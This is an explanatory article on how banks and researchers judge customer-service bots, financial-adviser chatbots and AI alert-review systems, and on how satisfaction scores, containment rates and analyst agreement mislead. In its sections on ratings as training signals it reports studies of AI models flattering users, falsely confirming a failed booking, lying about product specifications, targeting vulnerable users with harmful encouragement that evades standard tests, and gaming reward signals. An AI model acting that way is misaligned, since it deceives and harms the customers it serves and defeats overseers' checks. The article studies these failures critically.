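If s is the true share of satisfied customers and k is how many times as likely they are to answer as unsatisfied ones, then

reported satisfaction = (s × k) ÷ (s × k + 1 − s)

For the bot, s is 0.64 and k is 2. The score can also understate satisfaction, because angry customers are sometimes the most eager to reply. If unsatisfied customers were twice as likely to answer, a true satisfaction rate of 78% would appear as 64%.

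A larger survey does not correct this error. If the bank had 100,000 customers with the same habits, it would have 16,400 ratings of its bot and still report 78%. Of the bot's 1,000 customers, 128 are known to be satisfied and 36 to be unsatisfied, so based on the ratings alone, the true satisfaction rate could be anywhere from 12.8% to 96.4%.

The bank can narrow the range by contacting a random sample of the customers who did not answer and pursuing them until most of them do. In the example, it would find that about 61% of the silent customers were satisfied. Weighting the two groups by size gives the true figure:

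16.4% × 78% + 83.6% × 61% = 64%

This costs more than an automatic survey, but the bank needs only a few hundred such calls for a rough estimate. Checking complaints costs less. According to its annual report, Klarna records each complaint, classifies its cause and looks for trends every month. A rise in complaints about one type of problem could reveal a weakness that the average score does not show, although customers who give up quietly do not complain either.

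### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

Commonwealth Bank judged its voice bot by the number of calls rather than by a survey. The bot went live on the customer enquiries line in June 2025, according to the Finance Sector Union, which represents the bank's staff. iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles* describes a system that asks callers what they need and passes them to a suitable specialist. The bank said automating simple queries let its staff focus on complex ones.

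In July the bank announced that it no longer needed 45 customer-service roles. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, the bank justified the cuts by claiming that the bot had reduced call volumes. Press reports at the time put the claimed fall at 2,000 calls a week. If that figure is right, the fall was about nine calls per role per working day, and each call would have to take around 50 minutes to fill a seven-and-a-half-hour shift. The bot may also have shortened the calls that still reached staff, but the fall in volume alone would hardly have justified 45 redundancies.

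Union members called the claim "an outright lie". The union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phone. It also accused the bank of refusing to be open about its call volumes, and took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

The bank reversed the cuts in August. It told Information Age, an Australian technology publication, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that this error meant the roles were not redundant. It apologised to the employees and said it should have been more thorough. The union said those affected could keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or take redundancy.

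In that statement, the bank admitted misjudging how many staff it needed, but it did not say that the bot had failed, that calls had risen or that it had misled anyone. According to the union, management also admitted that it "didn't properly consider that an increase in calls would continue" for several months. That would confirm the rise in calls, but the admission is reported only by the union, which was in dispute with the bank. The claims about overtime and team leaders answering calls also come only from the union. The reversal makes the union's account more plausible, since a bank with falling demand would have had less reason to keep the 45 staff, but the bank could also have backed down to end a damaging dispute.

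### Containment and resolution

"Fewer calls" can mean that fewer customers ring the bank or that fewer calls reach staff. A bot that answers the phone mainly affects how many calls reach staff, which banks track with the containment rate. But if the bot doesn't solve the problem, it can increase the number of calls to the bank.

Suppose 10,000 customers call a bank. The bot handles 6,000 of these calls without passing them to a human agent, but 2,000 of those callers ring again because they still have the problem.

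containment = 6,000 ÷ 10,000 = 60%

resolution by the bot = (6,000 − 2,000) ÷ 10,000 = 40%

total calls = 10,000 + 2,000 = 12,000

If all 2,000 repeat callers reach a person, staff take 6,000 calls. A manager who looked only at the containment rate would have planned for 4,000, so staff would have 50% more calls than expected. This could lead to the kind of overtime the union described, but no public evidence shows that repeat calls caused it at Commonwealth Bank.

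A bot's containment rate can rise even when the bot fails to solve customers' problems. If it also contains the 2,000 repeat calls without solving anything, the bank records 8,000 contained calls out of 12,000, and the rate rises by seven points to 67%. To prevent this, the bank can count problems instead of calls, and treat a problem as solved only if the customer doesn't return with it.

The 40% is an upper limit, because some of the 4,000 customers who did not ring again may have visited a branch, sent an email or given up. If 500 of them gave up, the bot resolved only 35% of the problems. The bank also has to decide how long to wait for a repeat call. A customer whose refund fails to arrive may not ring for two weeks, so a bank that waits three days would count the problem as solved. If it waits six months, it may count unrelated calls as repeats.

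Klarna's 25% drop in repeat inquiries is therefore better evidence of resolution than its satisfaction score or the number of chats its bot handles. But Klarna first announced the drop after only a month, when the most recent customers had little time to come back. Simple questions are probably less likely to lead to repeat inquiries, so comparing the bot's chats with the staff's would favour the bot even if it were no better at solving problems. A drop measured across all of Klarna's contacts would avoid that bias, although some of it could still come from customers who had given up.

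Klarna's annual report states that customers can ask for a human agent or request a callback if the bot cannot solve their problem. Making it easy to leave the bot lowers the containment rate but makes it more meaningful, because customers who stay with the bot are more likely to have got what they wanted.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

To know how many calls a bot prevented, a bank needs to know how many it would have received without the bot:

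effect of the bot = calls with the bot − calls there would have been without it

The bank can count the first number but not the second. A before-and-after comparison uses the number of calls before the launch in place of the second, which works only if nothing else changed.

Suppose a bank received 50,000 calls a week before it launched a bot and 48,000 afterwards. If calls would have stayed at 50,000, the bot prevented 2,000. If they would have fallen to 47,000 anyway, perhaps because a busy season had ended, the bot added 1,000. If they would have risen to 53,000, it prevented 5,000. A bank may also introduce a bot because calls are unusually high, in which case they would tend to fall even without it.

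The same reasoning applies to the union's evidence. If calls to Commonwealth Bank were rising, they might have risen faster without the bot. Rising calls were a good reason to keep the staff, but they do not prove that the bot was useless. The bank announced the cuts in July, a month or so after the launch, so it had little time to tell a lasting change from a temporary one. The 45 roles were a small share of the 2,400 contact-centre staff that Information Age mentions. If the work grows in line with calls, a 2% increase would be enough to keep 45 more people busy.

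Klarna's customer service and operations costs fell by about the same percentage in the year before its bot launched as in the bot's first year. They were $287 million in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024, according to figures that Fintech Takes, a newsletter on financial technology, took from the documents Klarna filed before selling shares in the United States. Costs fell by $47 million (16%) in 2023 and by $37 million (15%) in 2024, the year that began with the bot's launch. At the 2023 rate of decline, they would have been about $201 million in 2024, slightly less than Klarna actually spent.

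The bot may still have saved money. Klarna might have run out of other savings by 2024, in which case costs would have levelled off without the bot. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that human agents were already using an AI assistant before the bot went live, so AI may also account for some of the earlier fall. The yearly totals are consistent with either a large saving from the bot or almost none.

In its results for the first quarter of 2025, which Finextra reproduces, Klarna credits AI with a 40% fall in customer-service costs per transaction since the first quarter of 2023, from $0.32 to $0.19. The choice of starting point matters here too, because the period begins about a year before the bot's launch.

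Siemiatkowski told CBS News that the bot's estimated $40 million benefit in 2024 was the difference between what Klarna had expected to pay its customer-service suppliers and what it would now pay. Comparing spending with what it would have been without the bot is the right method, but the result depends on the accuracy of Klarna's budget. If Klarna had budgeted $10 million too much, the estimate would be $10 million too high.

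A before-and-after comparison can also make a bot look worse than it is. Klarna's spending on customer service and operations rose from $42 million in the third quarter of 2024 to $50 million a year later, despite the reported savings. But its number of active users grew by 32%, so the cost per user fell by about 10%. A bank could separate the bot's effect from such growth by sending a randomly chosen group of customers straight to staff, then comparing how many problems were solved for each group and at what cost.

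## Satisfaction and the quality of advice: experiments with language models

A customer who asks a bank's chatbot to unfreeze a card soon knows whether it worked, but one who asks which shares to buy may not know for years whether the advice was good. Even a survey that every customer answers can therefore reveal little about the quality of the advice. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) compared people's ratings of a chatbot adviser with an expert's assessment of the choices they made after talking to it.

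### The financial-adviser study

The researchers recruited 64 people at a university and analysed the results of 60. Each participant played an investor described in a short text, such as a cautious one who wants regular dividends. The adviser ran on Llama-3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024. It asked about the investor's preferences and then discussed four shares, one at a time. Participants ranked the shares by how much they wanted to invest in each and rated the adviser from 1 to 7 on seven statements about trust, usefulness and satisfaction. Everyone then repeated the exercise with another version of the adviser.

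In one group, 29 people compared an adviser that used the investor's preferences with one that did not. In the other, 31 people compared two adviser personas, one "extroverted" and one "conscientious". The researchers instructed the extroverted adviser to be outgoing, agreeable and open, with little conscientiousness or neuroticism, and the conscientious adviser to be the opposite on each trait.

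To score the advice, a financial expert checked how many of the investor's three preferences each share met, and ranked the shares accordingly. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between the participant's order and the expert's. It is 1 if the two match, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 on average for random guesses. For four shares without ties,

rank correlation = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank ÷ 10)

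so a participant who only swapped the top two shares would score 1 − 2 ÷ 10 = 0.8. The score measures whether the choices suited the investor, not whether the shares made money.

| | Not personalised | Personalised | Extroverted | Conscientious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the expert | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Overall satisfaction (1 to 7) | 5.3 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Willingness to use the adviser | 5.3 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
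| Emotional trust | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.0 |

According to the paper's abstract, participants were more satisfied with the extroverted adviser and trusted it more, even though its advice was worse. The data support this only in part. The difference in satisfaction was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). Emotional trust differed significantly only among people whose preferences both advisers had recorded reasonably well (p = 0.034). With seven statements to test, a cautious analyst would want a p-value below about 0.007. The difference in willingness to use the adviser meets that threshold (p = 0.005).

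The sample for these ratings was probably smaller than 31. All the published averages for the two personas are multiples of 1/26, which suggests a sample of 26, fewer than the 29 people the researchers had calculated they needed.

The paper also reports no significance test for the difference in advice quality between the personas. If participants had ranked the shares at random, a gap of at least 0.14 between the two averages would appear more than a third of the time. The extroverted adviser may well have given worse advice, because it used more positive words and tended to overlook serious drawbacks, but the study is too small to show this.

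There is better evidence that participants struggled to recognise good advice. When the personalised adviser had recorded more than half of the investor's preferences correctly, the correlation with the expert rose to 0.48, significantly above the 0.11 without personalisation. When it had not, the correlation was −0.23, so participants tended to favour unsuitable shares. Yet on average they felt equally well understood by the personalised adviser and the one that had no information about them (5.7 and 5.8). They did rate the personalised adviser higher for providing the knowledge they needed (6.0 against 5.5, p = 0.026), so their ratings were not entirely random.

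Participants played a role and had no money at stake, and university recruits interested in investing may differ from a bank's customers. Current models are far more capable than Llama-3.1 8B and would probably record preferences more accurately, which would improve the advice but not customers' ability to judge it.

No direct replication seems to have appeared yet. A larger experiment, *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), asked 285 US adults to judge advice on eight financial decisions. The recommendation stayed the same, but it was written in the style of an AI system, an expert or an online community. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), which appears to report the same experiment, adds that the versions also had the same facts, figures and core reasoning. Style affected how clear and how safe the advice seemed, and participants preferred the expert style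 even without a label naming the source. Their views on points such as clarity and risk accounted for 83% of the variation in how far they intended to rely on the advice. The experiment shows that presentation alone can change a rating, but it cannot show whether people notice bad advice, because it did not vary the quality of the recommendation.

### Why customers cannot judge advice when they receive it

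People had trouble judging the quality of financial advice before they could get it from chatbots. In 2012 ASIC, Australia's financial regulator, published a study of 64 real cases of retirement advice from human advisers. It graded 39% of the advice as poor, 58% as adequate and 3% as good. According to InvestSMART, an Australian investment website, 86% of the clients thought they had received good advice and 81% trusted it "a lot". That means 25 clients received poor advice and 55 thought their advice was good. Only 39 received advice that was adequate or better, so at least 16 of the 25 with poor advice must have thought it was good.

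Clients can easily miss what an adviser leaves out. About 44% of the written advice did not address how long the client's money would last in retirement, and some advisers ignored crucial topics such as debts. ASIC's commissioner pointed out that people who understand personal finance well are less likely to need an adviser.

Waiting for the results helps less than one might expect, because returns also depend on luck. Suppose good advice earns one percentage point a year more than bad advice on average, but the difference varies from year to year with a standard deviation of ten points. If the variation is normal and independent each year, then

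chance that the good advice is ahead after n years = Φ(0.1 × √n)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance is 54% after one year and 62% after ten, and it would take about 270 years to reach 95%. A client who waits a decade before rating the adviser would still often reward the wrong one. ASIC and Takayanagi's team avoided this problem by having experts judge the advice against the client's needs instead of the later returns.

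### How ratings become a training signal

A misleading rating does limited damage if it only appears in a management report. It can do more if developers use it to train the bot. Reward learning, a common way to train language models on people's judgements, works roughly as follows:

1. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it on examples of good answers.
2. They collect feedback on its answers. People may choose the better of two answers, or users may click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
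3. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict this feedback and give any new answer a score.
4. The language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.
5. Developers usually limit how far the language model can move from its original behaviour, because the reward model is less reliable for unfamiliar answers.

For comparisons between two answers, the reward model typically uses the formula

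chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

so an answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time.

Training can turn a small difference in ratings into a large change in behaviour. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use an idealised form of the training step, in which

new odds = old odds × e^(β × difference in score)

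and β stands for how hard the training pushes. Suppose an adviser bot gives cheerful and cautious answers equally often, and that 70% of customers like the cheerful ones and 60% the cautious ones. If the score is simply the share of good ratings and β is 20, the odds of a cheerful answer rise from 1 to e² = 7.4, and the bot is now cheerful 88% of the time. Whether the advice suits the customer does not enter the calculation.

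### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

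OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because users had responded well. It changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. An earlier statement, reposted on OpenAI's forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), conceded that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

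The trial was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same proxy that had helped train the model. A model that has learned to please users in the moment will tend to do well in a test of whether it pleases them. It is less certain how much the ratings contributed to the problem. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and has not published a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the ratings.

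### Experiments with user feedback

Researchers have isolated the effect of ratings more cleanly in simulations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked an assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. A bank's chatbot could face the same incentive when a refund fails.

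In another setting, a chatbot talked to users about personal problems such as drug use. Only 2% of them gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these vulnerable users and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Someone who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not distinguish this model from the original.

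The researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the false confirmations, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. The experiment shows that training on ratings can produce such behavior, but it doesn't measure how often this happens with real customers, because the simulated users were designed to be exploitable.

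Meta has tested a milder version on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with rewards for helpfulness and safety, giving the new reward no weight, a moderate weight or a high weight. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

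| | No weight | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts, compared with no weight | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score, compared with no weight | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly and for no reason. Only about 0.1% of replies had received a heart before, so the high weight produced about 280 more hearts per million replies, along with 20,800 more replies containing "bye". The helpfulness score comes from another reward model, so it is a proxy too, but Han's team also saw the unnecessary goodbyes in the conversations.

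Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. This would be a serious flaw in a financial adviser, since the advice in Takayanagi's study was useful only when the adviser had understood the investor's preferences. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on Meta's chatbots for social conversation, found a related bias in thumbs-up ratings. Users often rate a bot's final answer but not its clarifying questions, so a model trained to predict these ratings favours long answers over questions. The engineers did not train directly on user ratings and used them only to help rank candidate answers.

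Their decision also followed a failure with a different reward model. By that model's scores, the chatbot's twelfth version won 70.7% of comparisons with its predecessor on users' prompts, but in a live test the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The new version had won only 43.7% of comparisons on a separate set of internal prompts, which could have warned the engineers. They now aim to keep the win rate below 65%, and later versions improved engagement again. Engagement is a reasonable goal for a social chatbot, but a bank would not want customers to spend longer discussing a disputed charge.

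Asking for the rating later, once the user has seen the outcome, can help. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot recommended products to simulated shoppers. A shopper who bought something unsuitable scored −1, one who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on the price. Training the chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation raised satisfaction but pushed this score below zero. The chatbot had learned, for example, to claim that a television had a resolution it lacked. When shoppers saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before giving their rating, training raised both satisfaction and the score.

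A bank could use the same method to reveal a fund's fees or a penalty for early withdrawal before asking for a rating. A simulated market return would be less useful, because the rating would again depend partly on luck.

### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far developers can push a model towards a proxy before quality suffers. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large reward model as the standard of truth and trained smaller ones to imitate it. In their simplest method, best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. They found that

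true quality = d(a − bd)

where quality is relative to the original model, and a and b depend on the reward model and its training data. The distance d measures how much the selection changes the model's typical answers. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n.

With a = 1 and b = 0.1, quality peaks at d = 5, where it is 5 × (1 − 0.5) = 2.5. It returns to zero at d = 10, and beyond that the selected answers are worse than the original ones. The small reward model's score keeps rising throughout, even as quality falls, which is an example of Goodhart's law. These values of a and b are only illustrative. Gao's team tested up to 60,000 answers per question, or d ≈ 3.2, and reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers. Where quality fell in their best-of-n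 experiments, it did so at distances much smaller than 5.

They found a different curve, d(a − b log d), for reinforcement learning, in which the model itself changes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that this curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, so the problem persists without a separate reward model.

Gao's team found that more feedback improved the results but could not describe the effect of its quantity with a simple formula. Aouad and colleagues have since proposed one. For M comparisons and a squared distance K = d², the best achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

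√(the smaller of log M and K)

Aouad and colleagues tested the part that depends on M with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted closely. Over that range the data grows 500-fold, but √(log M) rises by only about 40%. The safe distance also grows slowly. Each doubling of the data allows K to rise by about 0.7, so a developer who optimises much harder after collecting somewhat more feedback risks passing the peak. They also cite methods that reduce over-optimisation, such as combining several reward models or marking down answers whose scores are uncertain.

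These experiments had an important advantage that a bank lacks, because the feedback came from the same model that defined true quality and any errors in it were random. Random errors tend to cancel out, so the pattern persisted even when Aouad's team added enough noise to reverse about a third of the labels. Errors from customers who consistently prefer cheerful advice would not cancel out, and collecting more of their ratings would only make a reward model better at predicting that preference.

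### Where satisfaction is informative

Ratings still have some value. OpenAI regards them as useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Han and colleagues found that when a new user's share of thumbs-up ratings was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 5% higher. The same increase in the share of thumbs-down ratings went with 7% lower odds. These are only correlations, and customers may keep using a bot that serves them badly, but random clicks would not produce this pattern.

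How much a rating reveals depends on what the customer can check before giving it. In the Australian study, 61% of all clients had received advice that was at least adequate. Among the 55 who called their advice good, the share must have been between 55% and 71%, so a good rating was at best weak evidence that the advice was adequate. Suppose instead that a bot unfreezes 61% of the cards it handles, and that 95% of the customers whose card works give a good rating, as do 10% of the others. A good rating would then raise the probability that the card works from 61% to 94%.

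| Task | What the customer can judge at once | What the customer cannot judge yet |
|---|---|---|
| Unfreezing a card | Whether the card works | Very little |
| Explaining a fee | Whether the explanation is clear | Whether it is correct |
| Arranging a refund | Whether the bot confirmed it | Whether the money will arrive |
| Recommending an investment | Whether the adviser was clear and polite | Whether it suits them and what the adviser left out |

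The bank can survey customers who asked about a refund again once the money should have arrived. A later survey about investment advice would mostly reflect how the market had done, so an expert has to review a sample of the advice itself.

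## Written reasons and agreement with analysts: language models that review cases

Reviewing alerts takes an expert's time, and some banks now use language models for part of this work. A model may triage alerts, write the narrative that explains a case to an investigator or the authorities, or decide which cases to refer to a person. The bank wants correct decisions, with reasons that someone else can check. Because banks rarely learn the truth about a case, developers rely on three proxies: how often the model agrees with analysts, how good its written reasons look, and whether analysts approve of its work.

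### Agreement with analysts' decisions

*RiskTagger* (2025) describes a system that grades cryptocurrency accounts by money-laundering risk. The system's grade matched the majority vote of human experts on 95 of 113 accounts (84%). Both were "no risk" for 45 of those 95 accounts and "high risk" for only ten.

Agreement, like overall accuracy, is easy to achieve when most cases are innocent. Suppose analysts escalate 50 of 1,000 alerts. A model that dismisses everything agrees with them 95% of the time, and so does one that escalates 40 of the same 50 alerts and 40 others. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

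kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The first model has a kappa of 0 and the second a kappa of 0.59. But even a kappa of 1 would mean only that the model makes the same decisions as the analysts, including their mistakes. *AMLgentex* simulates one such mistake, in which a bank flags innocent accounts because they are connected to known launderers. If analysts made this mistake, a model that learned to make it too would score well on agreement.

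### Triage with evidence and counterfactual checks

Synthetic data avoids the problem of unknown answers. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) mainly used 20,000 artificial alerts, generated by a statistical model of a Danish bank's confidential data. Its system recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating each alert, but the data only labels alerts as suspicious or normal. The researchers therefore treated suspicious alerts as "escalate" and clearly normal ones as "dismiss". Borderline alerts could be labelled "monitor" if they fell within a band of scores or met a preset threshold.

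No alert in the data has "monitor" as its correct answer, and the published precision and recall cover only "escalate". A bank using this scheme could raise its precision by widening the middle band, so that doubtful alerts went to "monitor" instead of "escalate". Its recall would fall unless it counted the monitored alerts as caught.

The system retrieves evidence, such as transactions, customer details and the bank's policies. The language model must cite this evidence in its reasons, and software rejects citations to evidence that does not exist and figures that conflict with the source. The counterfactual checks then change a fact that the model gave as a reason, such as a link to a high-risk counterparty, and run the model again. If the recommendation stays the same, the stated reason may not have been the real one. Another check removes a cited document to see whether the model changes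 its reasons.

| | Precision | Recall | Citations that exist | Reasons adjust when key evidence is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 18% | 78% | – | – |
| Machine learning on the payment network | 46% | 71% | – | – |
| Language model alone | 31% | 60% | 62% | 39% |
| With retrieved evidence | 49% | 73% | 96% | 57% |
| With evidence and counterfactual checks | 53% | 75% | 98% | 76% |

Retrieval accounts for most of the improvement. In a set of alerts with 1,000 suspicious ones, the counterfactual checks would catch 20 more of them and avoid about 95 false escalations. The gain is modest, and the paper reports no margins of error and does not name its language models.

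The checks improved the model's reasons more, but part of that gain follows from the design, because the system accepts or rejects output using much the same tests that the researchers used to score it. Even with the checks, the model failed to adjust properly in about a quarter of the removal tests. A reviewer who only confirmed that the citations existed would have missed these failures.

### Empty reasons for referring a case

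When a model defers a case to a person, that person needs to know what is missing and what would settle the case. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026), from the Spanish bank Santander, measured how often a model's deferrals lacked this information. The study tested the language model Llama 3.1 70B on 300 invented cases, divided equally among credit approvals, fraud alerts, sanctions checks, money-laundering reviews and concentration risk. Each case had a risk score, a score for the completeness of its file and up to five warning flags. The model could approve, approve with conditions, escalate, defer or decline.

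In the text-only version, the model read the bank's policy and decided how to apply it. In the other version, fixed rules outside the model settled about a third of the cases. For example, they declined any case with a money-laundering flag and a risk score above 0.7, and deferred any case with a completeness score below 0.15. Software also made the model retry arguments that were too short or repetitive, and had it choose among three decisions generated in advance.

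A checklist scored each deferral for specificity and explanation, and a deferral below 0.3 on either counted as vacuous. In the text-only version, the model wrote one deferral that asked for further review "due to the complexity of the situation" and mentioned unspecified "risk factors". It earned 0.15 for referring to risk and 0.10 for exceeding 30 words, for a specificity score of 0.25. The checklist also awarded 0.10 for the word "specifically", so adding that word would have raised the score to 0.35, above the threshold, without giving the reviewer any more information.

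| | Text only | With fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous deferrals | 27% | 7% |
| Correct decisions | 42% | 91% |
| Decisions that changed when the case was reworded | 33% | 26% |
| Vacuous deferrals, incomplete files | 45% | 9% |
| Correct decisions, incomplete files | 33% | 39% |

The fall from 27% to 7% does not show that the model wrote better reasons. The fixed rules produce their reasons from templates, and the researchers gave every template a perfect score without applying the checklist. Of the deferrals that the model still wrote itself, about 41% were vacuous. The two figures imply that templates made up about 82% of all deferrals:

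82% × 0% + 18% × 41% = 7%

The templates give the exact score and threshold, so a reviewer may well find them more useful than the model's text. But this is the study's assumption, which it did not test with reviewers.

The number of deferrals was also small. The 27% figure and its margin of error could come from as few as three vacuous deferrals out of 11. The difference between the two versions was not statistically significant (p = 0.162), but it was significant for incomplete files (p = 0.004), where the perfect scores for templates again lowered the rate.

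The improvement in decisions is more credible. The researchers set the correct answers with rules about the same risk scores, flags and completeness, which favours a system that uses such rules. But the fixed rules settled only 33% of the cases, so they can explain at most 33 of the 49 percentage points gained, and the other safeguards must account for the rest. The researchers conclude that each safeguard is necessary, but their evidence is weak. Without the check for short arguments, vacuous deferrals rose from 7% to 11%, but letting the model generate its own options made it slightly less sensitive to rewording, contrary to their prediction.

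Their main conclusion comes from the incomplete files, where the version with fixed rules gave good reasons but made mostly wrong decisions. The scoring partly explains this pattern. The researchers fixed the correct answers before removing information, so a sensible deferral of an incomplete file could count as an error while the template reasons for it still received full marks. The advice to measure reasons and decisions separately is still sound, because a system can score perfectly on one and poorly on the other.

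A current model would probably write more specific reasons than Llama 3.1 and also satisfy a checklist more easily. Some systems use another model as the judge. *Co-Investigator AI* (2025) describes AI agents that draft the narratives for suspicious activity reports, including one that checks the drafts for coherence and compliance with the rules. A narrative can pass both checks and still contain wrong facts. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) found a similar gap in model-written reports on natural disasters. For one cyclone, the drafts covered the expected topics about as fully as professional reports, but across three disasters only 5–11% of the official figures from the same day appeared exactly in the drafts. Most of the official figures were missing from the social media posts the models worked from, so a better model could not have supplied them.

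### More alerts and better detection at OCBC

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for finding money mules at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. The system ran on live cases for one month with three full-time analysts. A conventional machine-learning model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week on 280 features, and a second program calculates which ten features affected each score most. A language model, which plays no part in choosing the suspects, then turns those ten features into a short narrative for the analyst.

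Yield is the share of reviewed alerts that analysts confirm as mules. Multiplying it by the number of alerts gives the last two rows.

| | Old rules | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per month | 211 | 302 |
| Yield | 61% | 89% |
| Confirmed mules | about 129 | about 269 |
| False alerts | about 82 | about 33 |

Alerts rose by 43%, while confirmed mules doubled and false alerts fell by 60%. A manager who judged the system by its alert count would have seen only a heavier workload. HSBC reports better detection with fewer alerts and OCBC reports it with more, so a rise or fall in alerts is weak evidence by itself of whether detection has improved.

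Analysts decide what counts as a confirmed mule, and the narratives may have made them more willing to confirm cases. But this is very unlikely to explain the whole gain. If only 61% of the 302 new alerts had involved real mules, as before, analysts would have had to wrongly confirm 85 of the 118 innocent customers (72%).

The paper also describes analysts reviewing 100 cases a week for four weeks, which makes 400 cases, not 302. One of the features is the number of police orders a customer has received, so the police may already have identified some of the mules. Selective labels may have biased the estimated recall of 82%, because it covers only cases that analysts had reviewed.

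The evidence is much weaker for the narratives than for detection. Evaluators scored narratives by three language models for 20 alerts on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written each one. The model OCBC chose got 4.2 for factual accuracy but only 2.9 for completeness. Common errors across the three models included exaggerating how much a feature had affected the alert's score, occasionally tenfold.

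All 20 alerts concerned confirmed mules, so the test could not show whether a narrative makes an innocent customer look guilty. That is a risk because OCBC instructs the model to list red flags but does not ask it for innocent explanations. One published narrative describes as suspicious the fact that "the entity has been around for a considerable time (over 32 years)". The customer's age was the most influential feature overall, so the model may have mistaken a 32-year-old person for a long-established account. The analyst confirmed the case anyway, so a correct verdict does not establish that the reasons given are sound.

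Analysts told the researchers that the narratives reduced their effort and helped them judge quickly whether an alert was plausible. This is useful feedback, but only about convenience. Zhang and colleagues also cite research in which over 90% of non-experts found such narratives convincing, but a false narrative can also be convincing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which users mistook a fluent style or citations for a sign of accuracy.

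### When reviewers stop checking

At a yield of 89% and 100 cases a week, each of OCBC's three analysts would review about 33 cases a week, of which about four would be false alerts. People find it hard to stay alert for rare errors, and *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders are starting to worry about this "automation complacency". In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, one participant said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others checked less when they were short of time or the stakes were low, which can be reasonable. Another participant pointed out that even a long interaction could be mindless, so the time an analyst spends on a case does not prove that the analyst checked it.

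A model looks better when analysts check its decisions less. Suppose a model decides 1,000 alerts and gets 850 right, and that an analyst who properly checks a case corrects 80% of the model's errors and adds none.

| | Analysts check every case | Analysts check a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 120 | 30 |
| Agreement with the model | 88% | 97% |
| Errors in the final decisions | 30 | 120 |

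Agreement rises by nine points while the number of errors quadruples. If the bank uses the final decisions as its benchmark, the model appears 97% accurate, although its true accuracy is still 85%. Retraining the model on those decisions also trains it on the 120 errors. OCBC feeds its analysts' verdicts back into training, so it depends on them to keep checking.

If the bank later removes the analysts, it will have no new human decisions to compare with the model's. It can keep testing the model against old decisions, but these become less relevant as criminals change their methods. Cases with known answers would provide an independent test. Slowing reviewers down may also help. Martin (2026), in *CommBank research warns against blind trust in AI*, reports that Commonwealth Bank and MIT recommend "beneficial friction" to keep staff from relying too much on AI.

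### Human analysts are inconsistent too

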